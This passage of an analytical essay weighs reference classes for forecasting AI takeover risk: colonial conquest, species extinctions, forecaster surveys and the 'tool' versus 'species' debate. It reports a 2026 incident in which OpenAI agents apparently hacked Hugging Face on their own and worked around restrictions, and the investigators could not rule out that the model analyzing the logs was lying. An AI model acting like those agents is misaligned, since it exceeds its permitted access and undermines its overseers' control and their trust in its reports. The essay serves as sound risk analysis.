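The Epoch index suggests that AI is improving quickly, but it doesn't show whether people are keeping up. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives a more direct indication. The investigators judged that they had too much material to analyze by hand in the time available, according to Mother Jones. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the hacks. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often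 too ready to accept the rogue agents' reasoning.

People are adapting too. After the Morris worm, computer experts set up an emergency response team, and OpenAI began changing its procedures within weeks of learning of its agents' behaviour. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the company then disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and introduced a system for reporting them. Whether this is fast enough depends partly on how soon more capable agents arrive. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expects extremely rapid advances within six months and is not sure there will be another warning in time.

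### How defenders of the tool view read the incidents

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 reply in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, treats the incidents as primarily a security failure, because known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* and rejects words such as "hacking". In his view, OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and they followed a logical path to an outside server.

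Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with more capable agents, but only if companies invest in research, turn the results into usable tools and change how they are run. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and prefer to defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, which they consider urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously.

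They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. But they think the incidents support their view that dangerous abilities emerge gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

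Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same events. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that better security would have stopped this attack. But their explanation makes AI seem less like electricity, because an electric motor can't work out a way around restrictions. Their admission about companies also weakens the earlier argument that firms have strong business reasons to supervise AI, so people may fail to control these agents even if they are able to.

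### Colonial contact without disease

Colonial contact is a useful case for feature-by-feature comparison because epidemic disease, one of the main causes of the loss of independence, has no direct counterpart in software. The other main causes were better weapons and ships, divisions among the people under attack, a continuing supply of newcomers, and the newcomers' desire for land, labour and trade.

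Excluding the Americas reduces the influence of epidemics and lowers the share of colonised countries from 83% to 77%. But in Africa, malaria had held Europeans back. Without disease, Europeans might have conquered much of Africa sooner and much of the Americas later, or not at all.

Events in Mexico support the second half of that guess, since the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out before smallpox arrived. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler, and two of his sons had fought a civil war just before Pizarro captured one of them. A healthy, united empire would have been much harder to conquer. But Spain could have kept sending ships, and industrial weapons would later have given Europeans another chance. The 77% is therefore still a reasonable estimate of how often societies eventually lost their independence, though conquests as quick as Mexico's would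 probably have been rarer.

Mass death is harder to assess. Epidemics caused most of the deaths in central Mexico, and nobody can work out from the totals how many people war, forced labour and hunger would have killed without the epidemics.

Of the remaining causes, division among the people who might have to resist is already present with AI, since companies and governments compete with one another. AI systems could be reinforced with copies of themselves, but each copy needs a computer, and people control the computers. Nobody knows whether future systems will have goals that bring them into conflict with people.

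In every colonial case, the people under attack also had not made the newcomers and could not switch them off. This condition is easy to overlook because it never varied. If it was essential to the outcome, the comparison fails Bartha's test as long as AI developers can switch their systems off, and becomes much stronger if they lose that ability.

The 77% is therefore best treated as an estimate conditional on AI systems becoming more powerful than people, having conflicting aims and escaping their makers' control. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of all three conditions being met would put the risk of disempowerment by this route at about 4%, while someone who thinks there is a 50% chance would put it at 39%. These estimates differ only because of how likely each person thinks the conditions are, which can't be judged from colonial history.

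### The theory that the comparison needs

The main objection to the method is that it depends on a reliable theory of how advanced AI would behave. The forecaster needs one to decide which causes matter and whether AI will have them, but she turned to history because she had none. She can drop the colonial record if she thinks developers will keep control, because their power over AI is then a critical difference, but that difference is only temporary if she expects them to lose control. The choice of six features also affects the result. Adding the ability to make copies, for example, would make AI look less like any of the five classes.

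Bartha discusses a more general version of this objection, made by the philosopher John Norton. Norton thinks that an analogy is justified by a fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountaintops. The inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth. For AI, the equivalent might be a law that sufficiently capable agents always take control from weaker ones. But anyone who knew this law could apply it to AI directly, and the fall of the Aztecs would only illustrate it. Norton also argues that a formal test like Bartha's would need further rules for recognising causes and other connections, and that those rules would need more rules in turn, leading to a regress.

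Bartha agrees that his test is not a complete logic of analogy, but he points out that people can reason well by analogy before they know a general fact that covers both cases. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. A mathematician who knows the proof can check that its main steps have counterparts in three dimensions and reasonably guess, without a theorem that covers both, that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Historians have no equally firm account of why societies lost their independence, so comparisons with AI have weaker support.

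Even so, some steps of the procedure don't depend on a theory of AI. Historians can study whether Tenochtitlan would have fallen without smallpox, whatever they think about AI. Some features of AI can also be observed, as the ability to act together was in the Hugging Face incident.

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he knew of no causal connection between these properties and the attraction of electricity to pointed metal, but he thought lightning might be attracted in the same way and proposed testing this. AI developers can likewise test whether agents respect limits or cooperate against instructions. They can't safely test whether humanity would keep control of much more capable systems, so forecasts of that outcome still depend heavily on theory.

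## Whether the choice of class only restates beliefs about AI

If a forecast of whether people will keep control of AI depends on a theory of AI, it is unclear what the reference classes contribute. A critic could argue that they contribute nothing:

1. AI fits several classes, and their base rates differ widely.
2. No neutral rule picks one of them.
3. People therefore pick the class that matches what they already think AI is.
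4. The base rate then repeats their opinion as a percentage and adds no evidence.

Steps 1 to 3 are largely right, but the conclusion is too strong. A historical record can change the forecast of everyone who gives it some weight, even if they still disagree.

### How far the premises hold

AI fits several classes, but not equally well for every outcome. Some classes fit only because they are so broad. A reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that people who doubt the danger can rely on a long list of things that have never happened, such as someone building human-level AI or supply chains running entirely without people. But every invention belonged to that class before it was made. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this reasoning, taken to its limit, implies that no change can be greater than the changes before it.

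Choosing a class is difficult without a neutral rule, and statistical rules can't provide one because they can't compare records of different events. But forecasters aren't free to choose any class, because comparing causes can still exclude one for a particular outcome. For example, someone who accepts that AI agents can work around restrictions has a strong reason not to use electric motors, which can't do this, as evidence about control.

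People on both sides come close to admitting that their beliefs about AI determine which reference class they choose. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their 2025 essay had the unusual goal of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their choice of reference class the deeper issue. It suggests that AI may belong in a new category because it imitates human thought, so its choice of category follows from a belief about AI.

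This need not make the choice arbitrary. A commenter on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* thought that when people choose a class to fit their conclusion, the conclusion comes at best from an inside view and at worst from wishful thinking. If a forecaster has good evidence about how AI works, a class she chooses on that basis is well supported too. Another reader of the adversarial collaboration's results proposed testing for wishful thinking by checking whether the forecaster reasons the same way about other subjects. If she trusts long theoretical arguments only about AI, she may be making an exception for an idea she is attached to.

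### A weighted sum

Simple arithmetic shows what the base rate adds. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will turn out to be either like a tool or like a new species. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then

(weight on tools × rate for tools) + (weight on species × rate for species),

where the weights are her probabilities for the two possibilities and add up to 100%. The first column of results below uses illustrative rates of 0.1% for tools and 30% for new species, and the others change one rate at a time.

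| Weight on species | Rates of 0.1% and 30% | Species rate halved to 15% | Tool rate raised to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 15% | 7.6% | 15.5% |

In the first column of results, the two forecasters agree about all of the history, but their forecasts still differ by a factor of almost five. The difference comes only from their weights, which are beliefs about AI, so the critic is right that the historical record can't settle this disagreement.

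The extinction record still counts as evidence for both forecasters. If archaeologists showed that humans had caused only half as many extinctions as people thought, both should roughly halve their estimates, though the ratio between the estimates would barely change. The record of tools matters much less. Raising its rate tenfold adds less than one percentage point to either estimate, so anyone who gives the species class even a 10% weight has little reason to argue about exactly how dangerous past inventions were.

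### Freitas-Groff's defence

Freitas-Groff found the charge of reference class tennis informative but "not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their rates suggests a reasonable range, and the exercise shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

The critic can answer the first two reasons. Judging a class plausible already involves beliefs about AI, and the range depends on which classes someone thought to include. The remaining reason is stronger because it holds whatever one believes about AI. With the illustrative rates, an estimate of 20% requires a weight of about 67% on the species class, and an estimate of 0.12% requires about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500. Few people could justify being that sure that AI will not resemble a new species. Someone who gives the class a 10% weight can still reach 0.12%, but only by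 putting the danger from a new species at 0.3% instead of 30%, and she must then explain why AI would be a hundred times less deadly than the example assumes.

Freitas-Groff also argues that history can test some theories about AI. If intelligent agents in general tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, as some people expect AI to do, then intelligent animals should too. They do, but natural selection favoured animals that survived, so this supports the theory less than it first appears to.

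Accepting a class also limits what a forecaster can reasonably say. Extinction rates within the species class run from under 2% to 88%, so a forecaster who accepts that class can still defend a wide range of estimates for extinction. Her range for disempowerment is much narrower, because about 95% of large mammal species died out or declined. If she writes down her class and counting rule before the outcome is known, she also can't switch later to a class that happens to fit.

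### Two groups of forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account of these discussions between sceptics and worried participants, held in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under AI control would not have counted.

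The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, and one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, so a base rate affected at least one forecast.

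*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups also had different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. This fits the claim that people's reference classes match their opinions, but it doesn't show which came first. The organisers recruited people for their opposing forecasts, which might have differed because the participants already had different reference classes in mind.

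The two groups sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same class. One worried participant expected AI to shape the planet more than humans do, just as humans now shape it more than other mammals do. A sceptic pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every last one. Both compared AI's relationship to humans with humans' relationship to animals, so they disagreed about the rate within the class as well as its weight.

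The researchers also asked when AI would replace humans as the main influence on the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over animals in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and only three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Most sceptics therefore don't seem to have expected AI to remain a tool forever. They expected the transfer of power to take centuries longer than the worried group did, and they thought it would be hard to kill everyone.

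### Questions that could change their minds

Participants looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. The table gives median answers for five of these questions. Each median comes from a separate ranking, so the figures in the same row may belong to different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
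|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The computing needed for top results in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
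| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The question about evaluators reduced disagreement the most, but only slightly. In the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues treat as typical, the sceptic began at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%. A positive finding would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a negative finding would narrow it to about 19. Both participants thought a negative finding was more likely, so on average the gap should shrink by about one point. The published figure is 1.2 points, or 5%, apparently because the researchers measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points.

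Members of the worried group also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The worried group would be far less concerned if the alignment researchers were too, whereas the typical sceptic wouldn't change her forecast. These responses could reflect group loyalty, which would support the critic. But Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

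Participants disagreed about whether faster growth, even on the scale of a new industrial revolution, would signal danger. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Those who found it reassuring reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if it was producing so much.

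The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have come close to settling the question about disabling a system. The question's definition of power-seeking includes hacking without human direction, which OpenAI's agents did, and OpenAI stopped them once it knew. Whether stopping a group of agents counts as trying to disable the system they run on is debatable. If it does, the typical sceptic had given the event a 5% chance. That would count slightly against the sceptics' expectations, but by their own answers it should raise their estimate of catastrophe only to about 0.2%.

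### What the two camps share

People who make these comparisons publicly have also looked for agreement. AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In November, authors from both sides wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which begins by restating their differences. The *AI 2027* authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expect gradual change.

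The authors agree more about policy. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, which is only a rough guide, they agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also want independent audits, and they want governments to be able to track AI development and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. If the abstract is accurate, people can support these precautions without agreeing on a reference class.

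That doesn't give the two camps a shared forecast. In a guide to their thesis, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The weighted sum is similarly limited, because an estimate of 15% averages two very different futures, and hardly anyone expects one halfway between them.

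### Observations that would favour one side

Forecasters can change the weights they give each class as evidence arrives. Suppose two of them agree in advance that some event is three times as likely if AI resembles a new species as if it resembles a tool. If the event happens, a 10% weight on species should rise to 25%, and a 50% weight to 75%. With the illustrative rates, their overall estimates become 7.6% and 22.5%, which differ by a factor of about three, down from almost five. But if one of them decides afterwards that the event was equally likely either way, her weights won't change. The camps read the Hugging Face attack differently partly because they had not agreed beforehand what such an incident would mean.

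The next table lists observations that the two camps could agree on in advance. The "tool camp" expects AI to remain under human control, like earlier technologies, and the "species camp" expects it to become a powerful agent.

| Observation | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030, evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test | The tool camp should give more weight to classes in which the newcomer was an agent | The species camp should expect the danger to be smaller or further away |
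| Agents escape even though their developer had applied the best known controls | The tool camp should stop treating escapes as ordinary security failures | The species camp should become more confident in human control, provided the agents kept getting more capable |
| By 2030, the computing needed for top results in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | The tool camp should take the sudden rise of human abilities more seriously as a precedent | The species camp should lower its estimate of a very sudden leap |
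| A general-purpose assistant works reliably without special setup | The tool camp should expect broadly capable AI sooner | The species camp should expect unreliability to delay AI's effects for longer |
| AI radically transforms the economy by 2035 | The tool camp should give up electricity's timetable | The species camp should accept that timetable, but need not conclude that people will keep control |

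Narayanan seems to have made a commitment of this kind. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says he admitted that he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents can now work on some tasks for long periods with little help, which meets part of the condition. Whether any product meets all of it depends on how many kinds of task an assistant must handle to count as "fairly general", and the two camps could easily disagree about that at the end of 2026.
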